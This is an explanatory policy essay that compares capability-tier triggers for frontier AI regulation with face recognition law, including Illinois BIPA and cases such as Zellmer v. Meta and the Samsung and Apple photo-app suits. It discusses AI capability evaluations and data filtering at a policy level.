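# Regulating frontier AI by capability tier: lessons from face recognition law

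## What a capability tier is, and why face recognition is the comparison

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer questions in biology and operate a computer. Laws on frontier AI place duties on the companies that make these models, such as testing them for dangerous uses or publishing a safety plan. These laws need a trigger, which is a fact about a system, its maker or its use that brings a duty into force. One way to build a trigger is to sort systems into capability tiers according to what they can do, and attach a set of duties to each tier. The line between two tiers is a capability threshold, usually defined by a task that a system can perform or help somebody perform.

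Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its model Kimi K3.1 Pro both with and without material on cyberattacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, and the version trained without it solved 81%. Moonshot released the lower-scoring version for anyone to download, and nobody can reverse that release. If a law is to treat these two versions differently, what fact about them should it rest on, and how would a regulator establish that fact?

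O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran a more controlled version of the same comparison. They trained language models with the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. They left one model's data unfiltered, and from another's they removed every document with two or more terms from a list linked to dangerous biology, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered model did no better than chance on biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, asked without listing possible answers, while its scores on unrelated subjects stayed about the same. Neither model is dangerous in itself, but a regulator who knew only the design, the maker and the amount of computing used could not tell them apart.

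### Four kinds of trigger

Lawmakers have found training compute the easiest trigger to write down. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). Whether compute is a good proxy for danger is in dispute, since Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models of that year, including some frontier models, fell below the threshold, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

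A tier can also be defined by the developer's size, alone or combined with compute. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models from large AI developers. Under such a rule, a large company and a start-up could have different duties for identical training runs.

Legislators can also regulate a system by its purpose. The EU AI Act mostly does so for the systems it classes as high-risk, where the test is the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider declares. Some American states regulate by actual use instead. New York bars face recognition from schools, and Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for certain uses, such as real-time identification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). Purpose is an awkward test for Moonshot's two versions, which have the same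 purpose, and for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose to declare.

A capability trigger depends on what the system can do. Some AI companies have already set themselves thresholds of this kind. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of being able to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a threshold is much closer to what the law is meant to address than a count of arithmetic operations is, and it could in principle distinguish between O'Brien's two models or Moonshot's two versions.

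A drawback of capability tiers is that somebody has to test for the capability. The Frontier Model Forum describes one method, in which novices attempt a simulated version of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much more often those with the model succeed. American and British government testers instead ran Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on a simulated company network. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the most cyber-capable open-weight model of June 2026 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The testers' conclusion, which already has the form of a capability threshold, was that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once somebody directed it and gave it a way into the network.

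A test that a model fails is harder to interpret than one it passes, because better prompts, more tools or further training might have brought out more capability. Testers call this work elicitation. Public access to the evidence can also be limited. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator, judged how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role policymakers expect of them.

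### How a computer processes a face

Legislators have had longer to work on face recognition than on frontier AI. Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, and lawyers have argued since then about which legal duties should apply to which uses of a photograph of a face. Those arguments are hard to follow without knowing the steps in the technology. The Partnership on AI's *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* (2020) explains them for policymakers.

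The first step is detection, in which software scans a picture for faces and returns their positions. This shows only that someone is there. The software also locates landmarks such as the eyes and nose, which give the face's size and the direction it points. It then uses these landmarks to align the face, cropping and rotating the image so that each face sits in about the same position in the frame.

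Next the system turns the aligned face into a list of numbers called a face template. Engineers train the software to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and different lists for photographs of different people. Each system has its own format, so a template from Microsoft's software can't be used in Amazon's.

In the last step, the system compares the numbers in two templates and computes a match score, say between 0 and 1. It reports a match if the score is above a threshold that a person has set. The score measures similarity within that one system, and even a score of 1 does not establish that the two faces belong to the same person.

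Verification and identification differ only at this step. Let *s*(*a*, *b*) be the match score of two templates and *t* the threshold. In verification, the system compares the template *x* of a new face with one stored template *y* and checks whether *s*(*x*, *y*) > *t*, as a phone does when its owner looks at it. In identification, the system scores *x* against every template *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ in a database and returns the names of all those above *t*.

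Unlocking a phone and searching a collection of photographs use the same mathematics for each comparison, but the consequences differ. If the threshold lets through one wrong pair in a million, a stranger who picks up a phone has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it. A search through ten million photographs with the same software and threshold returns about ten wrong names. Wrong matches in such searches can end in false accusations, as Romine pointed out in *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, testimony to Congress on behalf of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency.

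The database, together with the software, also determines whom a system can identify. The Partnership on AI notes that training a system on a person's photograph does not enable it to recognise that person later; somebody has to enrol the face in the database.

Categorisation departs from this process much earlier, straight after detection. The software assigns a single face to a group, such as an age band, without needing a stored template. Patrick Grother, a scientist at NIST, explained the difference in Nextgov/FCW's *Decoding distinctions in biometrics*. Face recognition extracts mathematical information from two photographs and compares the results, so it needs something in storage to compare with. Face analysis, the usual American term for categorisation, works out something such as age from one photograph, after which "everything's gone". Grother added that the two use different algorithms.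 In 2023 NIST split its long-running evaluation into separate programmes for recognition and analysis to clarify the scope of its tests, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*.

Grother's account distinguishes cases by which algorithm runs and by whether all the data is deleted afterwards. The algorithm is part of the system, but deletion depends on the operator. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Nextgov/FCW that in most of the United States no law requires companies to delete the data immediately.

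### From detecting a face to naming a stranger

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington, arranged these functions on a single scale in March 2018. Its *Understanding Facial Detection, Characterization and Recognition Technologies* has five columns, each giving a question the software answers and the consent a company should obtain before using it. The forum calls categorisation "characterization".

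| Function | Question | Example | Can it identify someone? | Notice and consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is there a face in this picture? | Camera autofocus | No | None |
| Characterisation | What can one assume about this face? | Shop sign with advertisements by gender | No | Notice |
| Unique persistent identifier | What is this person doing, within a limited context? | Following a customer through a shop | Potentially, if linked to other data | Notice and a chance to opt out |
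| Verification | Is this person who they claim to be? | Access to a secure building | Yes | Notice and express consent |
| Identification | Who is this unknown person? | Suggested names for photo tags | Yes | Notice and express consent, with some exceptions |

The Forum's advice for commercial uses sets out a complete set of capability tiers on one page, though no regulator enforces it. Duties rise as it becomes easier to attach a name to a face. The middle row is the least familiar and probably the hardest for a lawyer to place. It covers cases such as a shop using cameras to recognise that the woman at the till stood by the shoes ten minutes ago, even though the shop may not know who she is.

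A single scale has drawbacks. The Forum ranks the functions mainly by how far they identify people, so categorisation is near the bottom, even though the same chart lists discrimination by gender or race among categorisation's risks. Schwartz rejects the suggestion that analysis without matching is harmless. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum took a middle position in Nextgov/FCW, saying that analysis carries risks of discrimination and inaccuracy, but that these are distinct from the risks of recognition. If Rice is right, functions in a lower tier may still need their own duties, which a law that only adds obligations as the tier rises would leave out.

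*Facial recognition* (2019), from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, lists tasks without arranging them in a ladder: detection, clustering, matching, identification and classifying. Clustering groups the pictures of each face in a crowd without naming anyone, much like the Forum's middle column. The terms vary between sources. The Institute uses "identification" for comparing a face with one specific identity, as in unlocking a phone, and "matching" for searching a watchlist. Romine, like most of the field, uses "identification" for the one-to-many search. A statute that didn't define "identification" could therefore apply to either task.

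Besides the task, the Institute wants people to specify the data, the deployment (live or after the fact, for example) and the purpose. Its survey suggests that purpose matters a great deal to the public. 77% of people were uncomfortable with shops using face recognition to track customers, and 76% with its use in recruitment, but they were more comfortable with police and airports using it. Yet a watchlist search is the same task in a shop as at an airport. Anyone who hopes to regulate by capability alone has to explain why the difference in purpose should not count, or find another way to account for it.

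### What the comparison offers, and a doubt about it

A law that names a technology without separating its functions can ban uses it was not aimed at. In 2019, San Francisco made it unlawful for city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" any face recognition technology (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny*, 2019). The target was surveillance, but the city had issued its staff many newer iPhones, which unlock by face, and the ban made those phones illegal (TechSpot, *San Francisco tweaks facial recognition ban*). The city amended the rule within the year so that employees could keep the phones but had to type in a passcode (Engadget, *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones*, 2019).

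In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still warning Congress that a broad definition of face recognition might restrict phone unlocking by accident, while a narrow one might miss later developments. Frontier AI poses a similar difficulty for legislators because it has many functions, only some of which call for strict duties. Face recognition law shows how courts and legislators have tried to deal with this. Litigants in Illinois have fought over the stage at which a scan becomes an identifier in Facebook's four-stage system, and the EU AI Act separately defines verifying, categorising and identifying people.

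The record from face recognition may not carry over to general-purpose models. Face processing is a pipeline, and an engineer can usually stop it after detection or leave out the database. A general-purpose model has no such separate steps, and its dangerous abilities may be the same ones that make it useful. Moonshot's figures are some evidence of this. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the exploitation tasks. K3.1 Pro, after much more training, solved 81% without the cyberattack material and 90.5% with it, so removing the material undid about a sixth of the gain. Much of what makes a model good at finding flaws to repair presumably also makes it good at finding flaws to exploit.

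AI benchmark results suggest something similar. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, and according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, its method can estimate that score from any subset of them. This would work poorly if abilities rose and fell independently. It is weaker evidence about rare, specialised skills, which a capability threshold would usually cover.

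The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is evidence on the other side, at least for factual knowledge in a fairly small model. Their filter removed one body of knowledge without visible damage to the rest, and the gap persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. But the filtered model answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. This resembles a face matcher and its database, since in both cases outside information supplies an ability the software lacks alone. The tasks in face analysis are also less separate than a diagram of the pipeline suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that systems built to verify identity may also estimate age, gender and emotional state along the way, because the same facial features help with both.

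## Facebook's face signatures: when a face scan counts as an identifier in Illinois

Pay By Touch let shoppers in Illinois pay with a fingerprint. When the company announced its bankruptcy, people began to worry about the thousands of fingerprints it had stored, and in October 2008 the state's legislators responded by passing the *Biometric Information Privacy Act*, or BIPA (Illinois General Assembly, 2008), as Ferrero recounts in *Identifiable to Whom?* (2025). The Act protects two kinds of data. "Biometric identifiers" are limited to retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. The Act explicitly excludes some data from this category, including photographs, demographic data, and physical descriptions such as height or eye colour. "Biometric information" is whatever a company derives from an identifier and uses "to identify an individual". Only this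 second definition mentions identifying anyone, and courts later disagreed over that difference.

Before a company collects either kind of data, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long, and get their written consent. It must publish a retention policy and destroy the data once the original purpose is over or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It must store the data with reasonable care. It may disclose the data only with consent or in a few other cases, such as under a warrant, and it may not sell the data at all. Government agencies are exempt.

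Individuals can sue over a violation without waiting for a regulator. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. According to Ferrero, the median class in consumer suits against digital companies has 63,450 members, so a single negligent violation against each member would cost about $63 million. Damages could once have been far higher because each scan could count as a separate violation. In 2024, legislators limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same data. Bloomberg Law's *Illinois’ Biometric Privacy Law Amendment Deemed Retroactive* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court has applied the change to cases already pending.

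BIPA's only threshold is whether a company collects anything on the list. A company that scans the geometry of a face owes all these duties, whether it wants to unlock a phone for its owner or find a stranger's name. The list contains measurements and doesn't mention what a system can do, so on a literal reading the trigger is the data a company collects. In 2024, a federal appeals court turned it into something closer to a capability trigger in a case about Facebook.

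### The four stages of a tag suggestion

In 2010 Facebook launched Tag Suggestions, which suggested names for the people in newly uploaded photos. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded pictures of him, and he sued the company (now Meta) for scanning his face without consent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against him in June 2024. Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) divides the feature into four stages, which follow the usual steps of face recognition.

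1. Detection: the software found each face and cropped it.
2. Alignment: it standardised the crop. If this failed, the process stopped.
3. Representation: it converted the aligned crop into a string of numbers, which Facebook called a face signature.
4. Classification: it compared the signature with stored face templates and suggested a name if one matched. Facebook kept templates only for its users, and it compared a signature only with those of users who had face recognition switched on and were connected to the person uploading the photograph.

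Facebook deleted each signature after the fourth stage, whether or not it had found a match, so the signature existed for a tiny fraction of a second. Engineers would normally call a signature a face template too, but Facebook reserved "template" for the lists it stored and tied to a user's profile.

The trial judge, James Donato, had ruled for Facebook because he thought it unreasonable to make a company get consent from strangers whose faces happened to appear in its users' pictures. The appeals court rejected this argument. BIPA protects the data of "a person" as well as "a customer", so it covers people who have no relationship with the company, and Illinois courts apply clear statutory wording even when the results are harsh or absurd. Facebook had no consent from Zellmer, so it had a serious problem if the numbers it produced at the third stage were a biometric identifier.

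### How "identifier" became a test of ability

Zellmer argued that a face scan counts as an identifier even if it cannot identify anyone, because the Act lists scans of face geometry as identifiers and mentions identifying a person only in its definition of biometric information. If legislators had wanted the same condition in both places, they could have written it twice. Nelson replied that being on the list is necessary but not sufficient, and that a listed scan still falls outside the Act if it cannot identify a person.

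The court took this second condition from the word "identifier", relying on *Bond v. United States*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision. Bond had spread chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob of her husband's mistress, who suffered a minor skin injury. Prosecutors charged her under a law that defined chemical weapons broadly enough to include any toxic chemical. The Supreme Court rejected that reading because nobody would ordinarily describe what she did as using a chemical weapon. Judges may use a term's ordinary meaning to limit a definition that stretches far beyond it. Nelson wrote that the ordinary meaning of "identifier" is "one that identifies".

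He also argued that everything on the list is unique to a person and can identify that person "in the proper context". He added that the Act requires companies to protect identifiers as carefully as "other confidential and sensitive information", which it defines as information that can uniquely identify a person, an account or property.

The argument from the list seems stronger than the one from *Bond*. Numbers that a company computes from a face to work out whose face it is are much closer to a biometric identifier than kitchen chemicals on a door knob are to chemical warfare. Ferrero also finds the list persuasive on its own, and points out that the use of *Bond* fits badly with the Illinois Supreme Court's habit of applying BIPA's text whatever the consequences for defendants. The opinion treats practical consequences unevenly. It rejects Donato's reasoning because practical burdens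 cannot override clear words, but a few pages later it supports its own reading by noting that Meta will not have to abandon key services.

The court overstated its support when it said that a "broad consensus" of other judges backed this requirement. A month before the ruling, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Getting BIPA Right* described the district courts as split, even though the firm was arguing for the reading that Meta wanted. In *Colombo v. YouTube* (2023, available on FindLaw), a federal judge in California told YouTube that its version of the argument was "not well taken". Two judges in Chicago also rejected the requirement in the months before the court's ruling, according to Ferrero.

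### "Could identify" and "is used to identify"

Judges who require a link to identification must still decide whether the Act covers a company only when it uses a scan to identify someone, or as soon as it has a scan that could.

Apple argued for the first version in 2020. The plaintiffs alleged that Apple's Photos app computed a "faceprint" for every face in a user's pictures and grouped the pictures by person. Apple said that the groups were anonymous until the device's owner typed in a name, and that it never received the name. In *Hazlitt v. Apple Inc.*, Chief Judge Nancy Rosenstengel found this reading too narrow. She wrote that the word "identifier" signals that the listed data "could be used to identify a person". She let the consent claim go ahead, adding that the plaintiffs had in any case alleged that the app identified the device's owner.

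Judge Edmond Chang's earlier ruling in *Rivera v. Google Inc* (2017), which allowed a suit over Google's face templates to proceed, contains both versions of the definition. Courthouse News quotes his conclusion that an identifier is a set of measurements of a body part "used to identify a person", while the passage that the Ninth Circuit later cited refers to measurements that "can be used" to do so. As the law firm Perkins Coie explains, Google won the following year because the court found that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the templates were identifiers, so Chang's wording did not affect the outcome.

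If a face template counts as an identifier only when it "is used" to identify someone, a company that builds templates of a million faces just to sort albums has no duties until it looks somebody up. This trigger depends on conduct and resembles the purpose test in European data protection law. If a template counts when it "could" be used to identify someone, the duties apply from the first scan. The legislators' reasons favour the second version. They wrote that a person can change a stolen social security number but has no remedy for stolen biometrics, and the harm from a theft doesn't depend on whether the company used the templates only to sort albums.

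The court in Zellmer's case asked whether a scan could identify a person, citing Rosenstengel's decision as especially persuasive. This broader test didn't help Zellmer, because Meta's argument was different from Apple's. Apple had said that it did not use its scans to identify people, while Meta said that it could not identify non-users from its scans.

### A product manager's declaration

To prove this, Meta submitted a sworn statement from Gary McCoy, a product manager at Facebook. He described a face signature as an abstract set of numbers that Facebook's own algorithm computed through millions of pixel comparisons. The numbers did not correspond to eyes, noses or the distances between them, and nobody could reconstruct a face from them. He said that Facebook did not store them and that non-users were "anonymous to Facebook".

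Zellmer answered that face signatures could predict a person's age and gender, that Facebook's system marked some faces as "recognizable", and that it recorded the coordinates of each face in the photograph, which gave the face's dimensions. The court thought none of these facts helped him. The mark meant only that an image contained a face good enough for the next stage, and the coordinates located the face without identifying the person. Predicting gender excluded about half the population, and adding age still did not single anyone out. The gender prediction was also unreliable, since the system had matched Zellmer to a woman.

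At this point in an American lawsuit, the party resisting judgment has to point to specific evidence that a jury could believe. Donato thought there was a real dispute about whether signatures could identify non-users, though he gave it only one sentence. The appeals court looked at the same record and found no real dispute. It concluded only "on the record before us" that face signatures cannot identify people, so another plaintiff with a better technical witness might get a different answer about much the same software.

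This is an awkward way to establish what a system can do. The algorithm was secret, an employee of the company described it, and the person seeking protection had to prove the employee wrong. The opinion mentions no experiment that made a template of Zellmer's face and checked whether his signatures matched it. Without that kind of elicitation, the claim that the signatures cannot identify him may only mean that nobody tried to use them that way.

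### The same feature in an earlier case

The Ninth Circuit had ruled on Tag Suggestions once before, in *Patel v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), which differs from the later decision in almost every other way. Judge Sandra Ikuta's opinion allowed three Facebook users from Illinois to continue their class action.

| | *Patel*, by Ikuta | *Zellmer*, by Nelson |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Facebook users | A man who had never used Facebook |
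| Data at issue | Stored templates tied to profiles | A signature deleted almost at once |
| Source of the facts | Mainly the plaintiffs' allegations | Evidence, chiefly McCoy's declaration |
| What the numbers contain | Geometric data, such as the distance between eyes, nose and ears | No geometric information |
| Question decided | Whether users could sue in federal court, and as a class | Whether a signature is an identifier or biometric information |

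The 2019 court decided that making a template without consent, as the users alleged, would injure a real interest in privacy. Ikuta wrote that Facebook could use a person's template to find them in any of the hundreds of millions of photographs uploaded each day, and perhaps one day in a picture from a street camera. The court did not decide whether a template is an identifier. The later court saw no conflict between the cases because Facebook had never made a template of Zellmer.

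The two sets of plaintiffs differ in what Facebook had stored about them. Ikuta describes a template as a face signature that Facebook has already matched to a user's profile. A template and an unmatched face signature contain the same kind of numbers.

Suppose a photograph shows Zellmer next to a friend who uses Facebook and has a template. At the third stage, the software runs the same algorithm on both faces and produces signature *a* for the friend and signature *b* for Zellmer. At the fourth stage, it compares both signatures with the stored templates. The friend's name appears because *a* is close to the friend's template, but *b* is close to none because Zellmer has no template. If Facebook then added a template for him, the same signature *b* would probably produce his name.

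Identifying someone therefore required both a signature and a database to compare it with. Facebook could not identify Zellmer from *b* with the templates it had, but McCoy's evidence doesn't show that signatures like *b* cannot identify anyone. His point about reverse-engineering concerns recovering a face from the numbers, which a matching system never needs to do. Tag Suggestions would not have worked for users if the numbers had not differed reliably from one person to the next.

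The law firm Mintz (2024) noted that the court had split the technology into operational steps. Mintz suggests that if the court had looked at the process as a whole, comparing faces might have seemed to require a biometric identifier somewhere. Judging the third stage alone also creates a timing problem. BIPA requires consent before collection, but Facebook's software couldn't determine whether a face belonged to someone with a template until the fourth stage, after it had already made the signature.

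The line between "cannot" and "does not" is also less firm than the court made it. Facebook had chosen to keep templates only for users. The complaint in the 2019 case alleged that people also tagged non-users in photographs. If they did, Facebook had at least some named pictures from which it could have made templates of non-users. Facebook could not recognise Zellmer partly because of its own policy, much as Apple's albums were anonymous partly because of Apple's policy.

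The court had some reason to consider only the database that existed. If judges could imagine any database they liked, every usable face scan would count as able to identify somebody, and the test would add nothing to the list. Zellmer's exposure was also very small, since Facebook kept nothing from which it could recognise him later. But that is a point about deletion, and a footnote in the opinion leaves open whether making a signature and deleting it almost at once counts as "collecting" it. A ruling on that question would have fitted the facts better. The court could have held that it does not count, which would have let companies avoid the duties by keeping nothing, without committing the court to a doubtful claim about what face signatures can do.

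Ferrero instead proposes that courts ask first whether a scan can be linked to one particular person, and then whether anyone could make the link, including a data broker or a business partner of the company that collected it. Several district courts have required that the collecting company itself be able to make the link, and this question recurs in the later suits over virtual try-on and photo apps. The proposal would probably not have changed the result for Zellmer, because Ferrero accepts the court's finding that nobody could identify Zellmer from the signature. Each face recognition system also has its own template format, so few outsiders could have used Facebook's numbers. The proposal would matter much more where one company makes the scans and another holds the names.

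None of this is settled law in Illinois. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, noted that a California court is not the usual authority on an Illinois statute and that other courts might disagree. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, had a chance to rule on the question in August 2026, in a case about Samsung's photo gallery. According to FindLaw's *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*, it assumed without deciding that face templates are covered, and ruled for Samsung on another point. Legislators have not resolved the question either. They last amended the definition of an identifier in Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* in August 2024, and it still does not mention the ability to identify.

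### How many categories make an identity

The court's remark about gender bears on where categorisation ends and identification begins. Nelson wrote that halving the population "fails to identify anyone", but a system that can halve the population once may be able to do it again with another characteristic. The illustrative arithmetic that follows does not come from the opinion.

Illinois has about 12.7 million residents. Suppose a system sorts people by characteristics that each split the population evenly and are independent of one another. After *k* characteristics, the number of people who still fit is 12,700,000 / 2ᵏ. One characteristic leaves 6.35 million people, ten leave about 12,400, and twenty leave about 12. The number needed to get down to one person is

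log₂(12,700,000) ≈ 23.6

so 24 such characteristics would usually be enough to single somebody out, although none of them identifies anyone alone.

The court was right about the evidence it had. Gender and ten equal age bands would still leave about 635,000 people. Real characteristics also narrow the group less than ideal ones, each of which would halve it. Hair colour and eye colour tend to go together, so the second narrows the group by less than half. A characteristic that nine people in ten share gives on average slightly less than half as much information as an even split, so it would take about fifty such characteristics to single out one person. Errors also accumulate, so a system that gets each of 24 characteristics right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all 24 right for only about 29% of people.

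But a system rarely has to search a whole state. Tag Suggestions compared a face only with people connected to the uploader. If the uploader has 300 friends, halving the group a little over eight times is enough to single out one person.

A capability test applied to one output at a time will miss a system that identifies people by combining estimates. Neither a gender estimate nor an age estimate can identify anyone on its own, but many such estimates together can point to one person. BIPA is poorly suited to cover such a system anyway, because it expressly excludes demographic data and physical descriptions. The court's test does not help. On Nelson's reading, a scan that cannot identify anyone falls outside the Act, but being able to identify someone does not bring in data that is not on the Act's list. A company that used 24 ordinary descriptions to pick one person out of 12.7 million,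 without scanning the geometry of the face, might not owe that person any notice.

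## Virtual try-on, photo matching and face unlock: suits and redesigns at the edge of the Illinois law

Plaintiffs have sued many companies under BIPA that scan faces without needing to know whose they are. For example, a cosmetics website has to find a customer's lips, and a phone has to group pictures of the same child. Judges in Chicago considered whether such scans could identify anyone well before the Ninth Circuit decided Zellmer's case against Facebook. Their answers have often depended more on what else the company knew than on the scan.

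### A name typed in beside the scan

Customers sued the pharmacy chain CVS, alleging that it scanned the geometry of their faces when it took their passport photographs. In December 2022 the court dismissed the suit, ruling that the customers had to allege that the scans made CVS "capable of determining their identities". Their complaint had not mentioned anything, such as a name or an email address, that would connect a scan to a person. Their new complaint added that they had typed their names, email addresses and phone numbers into a terminal in the shop before the scan, and in May 2023 the court let it go ahead. Judge Lindsay Jenkins recounts both rulings in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (2024, available on FindLaw) to show how courts apply this test.

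The scanning software was the same in both complaints, and the outcomes differed because of an on-screen form where customers typed their names. "Identify" can mean recognising the same face again, which a face template makes possible, or knowing whose record it is, which a typed name makes possible. If the passport software only checked that the head was straight and the eyes were open, its measurements might be useless for recognising anybody, even with a name attached. Facebook, by contrast, could probably have used Zellmer's face signature to recognise him again, but it had no name to go with it.

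Virtual try-on tools, which add make-up or glasses to a picture of the customer, have produced contradictory rulings. Four customers sued Estée Lauder over the tools of several of its brands, including Bobbi Brown, Smashbox and Too Faced. According to The Fashion Law, the company stressed that the complaint did not say they had given it their names or email addresses. Judge Jenkins dismissed the case, *Castelaz v. Estée Lauder*, in January 2024. Beauty Packaging's *Estée Lauder Wins Lawsuit Over Virtual Try-On Tool* (2024) reported that the customers had not shown how the company could connect the scans to anyone's identity. They could have relied on other information available to the company in addition to the scans, but they did not identify any. A month earlier, a court had dismissed a suit over another try-on tool for the same reason in *Clarke v. Aveda* (also on FindLaw).

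Other judges in the same district have let such suits continue. In *Kukovec v. The Estée Lauder Companies, Inc*, published on Justia, Judge Manish Shah allowed part of an earlier case over Too Faced's tool to go forward, so courts have ruled both ways on that brand's tool. In May 2024 Judge LaShonda Hunt of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to dismiss a suit against AS Beauty, rejecting the argument that a scan must be able to identify a particular person. MAC, which Estée Lauder also owns, lost its motion to dismiss under the stricter test because the judge thought the customer had plausibly alleged that MAC could identify her, according to BeautyMatter. These rulings all concern the allegations in a complaint, so none establishes what a try-on tool can do.

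### Image hashes and doorstep cameras

X, formerly Twitter, checks uploaded pictures for inappropriate content with Microsoft's PhotoDNA. The software turns each picture into a digital signature called a hash and compares it with those of other pictures. Mark Martell sued, arguing that making a hash of his photograph must have meant scanning his face. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2024, according to *Scope and contours of BIPA biometric ‘identifiers’ and ‘information’* by David Oberly, a lawyer who advises companies. The judge reasoned that scanning a photograph is different from scanning the face in it, and that Martell had given no reason to think the hash could identify him. The ruling fits the technology well, because a hash helps X find copies of a picture it already knows about but is no use for finding Martell in a different picture.

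Two weeks later, a federal judge in California let delivery drivers sue Arlo, which makes home security cameras. Arlo's "Person Detection" distinguishes people from animals and lets homeowners search for clips with people in them. That is detection, the lowest tier on the Future of Privacy Forum's scale. But the drivers alleged that the cameras mapped their faces, and they cited Arlo patents describing scans that could identify individuals. Oberly notes that the judge thought it "entirely possible" that evidence would later show no face scans at all. Companies don't always build what they patent, so the patents were weak evidence of what these cameras could do, but they were enough to get the drivers past the first stage.

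### Whose template is it?

Face unlock is verification, and it needs a template that distinguishes the phone's owner from a stranger. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court ruled in *Barnett v. Apple* that Apple did not have to publish a retention policy or get consent for Face ID or Touch ID, its fingerprint equivalent. The plaintiffs would have had an easy case if only the ability to identify mattered, but those duties apply to a company that possesses or collects biometric data. The plaintiffs argued that Apple did both because its software did, and the court said this argument "equates the product with the company". Users chose to turn the features on and could delete the data, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Apple kept any of it on its servers.

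Samsung's Gallery app was a harder case, because its users had no such choice. The app makes a template of every face it finds in the phone's pictures and groups the pictures by person, and the plaintiffs said they could not turn this off. Judge Jenkins dismissed their suit in July 2024 for two reasons. Samsung did not control the templates, since no one had alleged that they left the phone, and the templates could not identify anyone, since the app only grouped unnamed faces and left users to add names.

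Jenkins's point about names is weak as a description of the technology. An app that finds one woman in thousands of photographs has done the difficult part of identifying her, because a user can then label every photo of her by typing her name once.

In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld a later dismissal of the suit, ruling only on the question of control. Judge Lee's opinion, on FindLaw, reads "possession", "collect", "capture" and "obtain" as all requiring some control over the data, and holds that control over the software is not enough. Lee compares the phone to a camera lucida, a prism that projects a scene onto paper so that an artist can trace it. If the artist keeps a portfolio of portraits, the maker of the prism doesn't possess them. The comparison is shaky, because an artist decides to draw each portrait, whereas Gallery makes a template whenever it finds a face. Lee concedes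 that the comparison may stretch the Act too far. Lee's better argument is that the complaint never alleged that Samsung could access, change or use the templates. The plaintiffs suspected that templates had gone to Samsung's cloud with backed-up photographs, but they had nothing to support this. Lee accepts that a manufacturer knows far more about its software than its customers do, but points them to patents and other public documents.

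Apple's Photos app does much the same job as Gallery, but Apple also syncs data from it through iCloud. Rosenstengel's 2020 ruling that an identifier need only be usable to identify someone came in the suit over Photos. At a hearing in August 2026, Apple argued that it had not broken the law because the data is fully encrypted once it leaves the device (Swift, 2026, *Apple battles over encryption protections for biometrics in US Photos app case*). Rosenstengel rejected the argument on 30 September, ruling that Apple controls the data on its servers if it can lock, move or delete it, even if it cannot read it (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). Apple won only on "face crops", the cut-out pictures of faces. A trial would have to settle whether Apple has any control over faceprints that never leave a device, and whether a faceprint, which is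 a list of 128 numbers, counts as a face scan and could identify anyone.

In these cases, whether a company controls face data is separate from whether its software can identify people. If the encryption works as Apple says, Apple controls synced faceprints but cannot use them to identify anybody. The owner of a Samsung phone can put names to most of the faces in Gallery, but Samsung, which wrote the software, has no duties under the Illinois law. An Illinois company therefore needs to ask who holds the data as well as what the system can do with it.

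### What a violation costs

White Castle, a fast-food chain, had its employees scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use its computers. In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company violates the Act with every scan, not only the first. An employee who scanned a finger twice a day for a year of 250 working days could then claim 500 violations, or $500,000 at the rate for negligence.

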